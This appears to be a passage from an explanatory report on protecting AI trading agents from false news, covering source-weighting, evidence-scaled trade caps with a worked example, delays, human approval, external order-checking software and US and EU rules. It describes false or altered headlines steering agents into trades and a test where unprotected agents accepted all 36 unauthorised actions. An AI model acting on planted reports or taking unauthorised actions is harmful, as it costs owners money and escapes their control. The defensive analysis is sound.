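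When an item has no proof of origin, an agent can look for independent reports. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events that only one source reports, and counting near-copies as one source. This rule would let a forecaster act on doubts like those the AIA Forecaster's supervisor recorded. Zhang and Stadie haven't measured how much genuine news the rule would lead an agent to underweight, but it would probably affect exclusive stories most.

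### Limits on what one item can do

An owner can also accept that some false reports will get through and limit the resulting trades. Wang and Saxena propose requiring stronger evidence for larger trades and capping the effect of any unconfirmed item. In one version, a program gives each item a trust score from 0 to 1, based on evidence such as other sources and market data. The limit is then proportional to the score:

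largest trade = trust score × maximum share × account value.

They expect owners to adopt such limits sooner than signed news, because the limits need only small changes to existing software. They haven't measured how well the limits work.

Suppose an agent manages $20,000 and wants to put $16,000 into Corvane after reading an unconfirmed report of a takeover. A cap of 5% of the portfolio would reduce the order to $1,000. Assume that after the agent buys, the shares fall 20% if the report is false and rise another 10% if it is true.

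| | No cap | 5% cap | 5% now, the rest after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report is false | −$3,200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Report is true | +$1,600 | +$100 | +$666 |

The last column shows the result if the shares have already risen 6% when Corvane confirms the offer. The agent then invests the other $15,000 and earns $566 from the remaining rise, plus $100 from its first purchase. Acting late on true news costs it $934.

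If p is the chance that the report is false, waiting saves $3,000 with probability p and costs $934 with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when

p × $3,000 > (1 − p) × $934,

or when p is above about 24%. Never buying more than the first $1,000 would pay only if p were above 33%. These thresholds are far higher than the 1 in 1,000 used for the whole news feed. An owner who applied the cap to every item would therefore probably lose money by it. The case for a cap is stronger for dramatic reports from a single unknown source, which are much more likely to be false. Some owners may also accept a lower average return to avoid losing 16% of the account on one post.

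The cap should apply to each claim, not to each item that repeats it. Otherwise, five social media accounts posting the same rumour could lead the agent to invest 25% of the trading account. The software would also have to record which claim led to each order. In the fictional Nvidia trade that Ren and colleagues describe, the agent bought shares on two days because of one altered headline.

A cap also limits sales. If Corvane's chief executive really has been arrested, an agent that can sell only a small part of its holding will still take most of the loss. An owner might allow larger sales than purchases, but that would let an attacker trigger bigger sales with false bad news.

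Caps would reduce the effect on the market too. If 10,000 agents each bought $1,000 of shares instead of $16,000, their combined orders would fall from $160 million to $10 million, which is still equal to a full day's trading in Corvane.

Waiting before trading on a report gives someone time to deny it. A 30-minute delay would have been long enough for the false tariff story in 2025 to be corrected, but not for Avon's denial in 2015. The delay may cost little for an agent that makes one decision a day, but it could remove most of the profit for one that tries to react before other traders.

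Requiring human approval for large trades adds another delay, which may last all night if the owner is asleep. Approval is most useful when the request identifies the original source and lists what the agent couldn't confirm.

These limits should run in ordinary software outside the model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren and colleagues, describes a design in which an agent can only propose a trade. A separate program checks the agent's permissions and any required approvals before releasing the order. The designers tested it with 36 unauthorised actions and eight valid ones. An agent without this protection accepted all 36, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The separate program accepted none of the unauthorised actions and allowed all eight valid ones.

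That test was small, and it concerned whether the agent's actions were permitted rather than whether its information was true. If the owner allows the agent to buy $16,000 of shares, a purchase based on a false report is still authorised. The program could stop it only if its rules also covered the evidence behind the order.

### What regulators expect of firms

American regulators mostly apply existing rules to AI agents. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerages, reminds them in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that its rules don't depend on the technology a firm uses. Its Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The report also suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to data, record its actions, restrict its behaviour and involve people in its decisions. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic*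 (2026) states that its observations about agents create no new requirements.

Brokerages must also watch for market manipulation. FINRA found that some firms did not adequately monitor for suspicious patterns across different customers. Such monitoring might detect hundreds of agents buying the same small stock within minutes, but not necessarily the false post that prompted the purchases.

Supervision seems likely to become stricter. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA wants brokerages to tighten their controls on AI in 2027. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC's examiners will also scrutinise "super intelligence threats".

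Ren and colleagues explain that the SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires a broker that keeps electronic records either to store them so that nobody can alter them or to be able to recreate any record that someone changes or deletes. But the rule doesn't settle whether an agent's prompts, retrieved articles and memory count as records, so a firm could have a complete record of an order and no copy of the false article that led to it.

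The European Union has more specific rules for automated trading. Under its MiFID II law, algorithmic trading includes trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). An agent that chooses the price or quantity of its orders seems to qualify. According to Ren and colleagues, the main duties of investment firms that use such algorithms are to test them before use, check orders before they reach the market, monitor trading in real time, keep records and be able to shut the algorithms down.

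In February, the EU's financial markets regulator published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading firms, including their use of AI (ESMA, 2026). The briefing isn't binding, but in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. Ren and colleagues note that a firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm it obtains from another company. The briefing also covers hard and soft blocks on orders, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. A firm could use such blocks to enforce a cap on trades based on unconfirmed news.

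The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. Algorithmic trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Ren and colleagues think this duty may not apply directly to a trading agent. No expectation in their summary of supervisory texts specifically requires a firm to check whether the news its agent reads is true.
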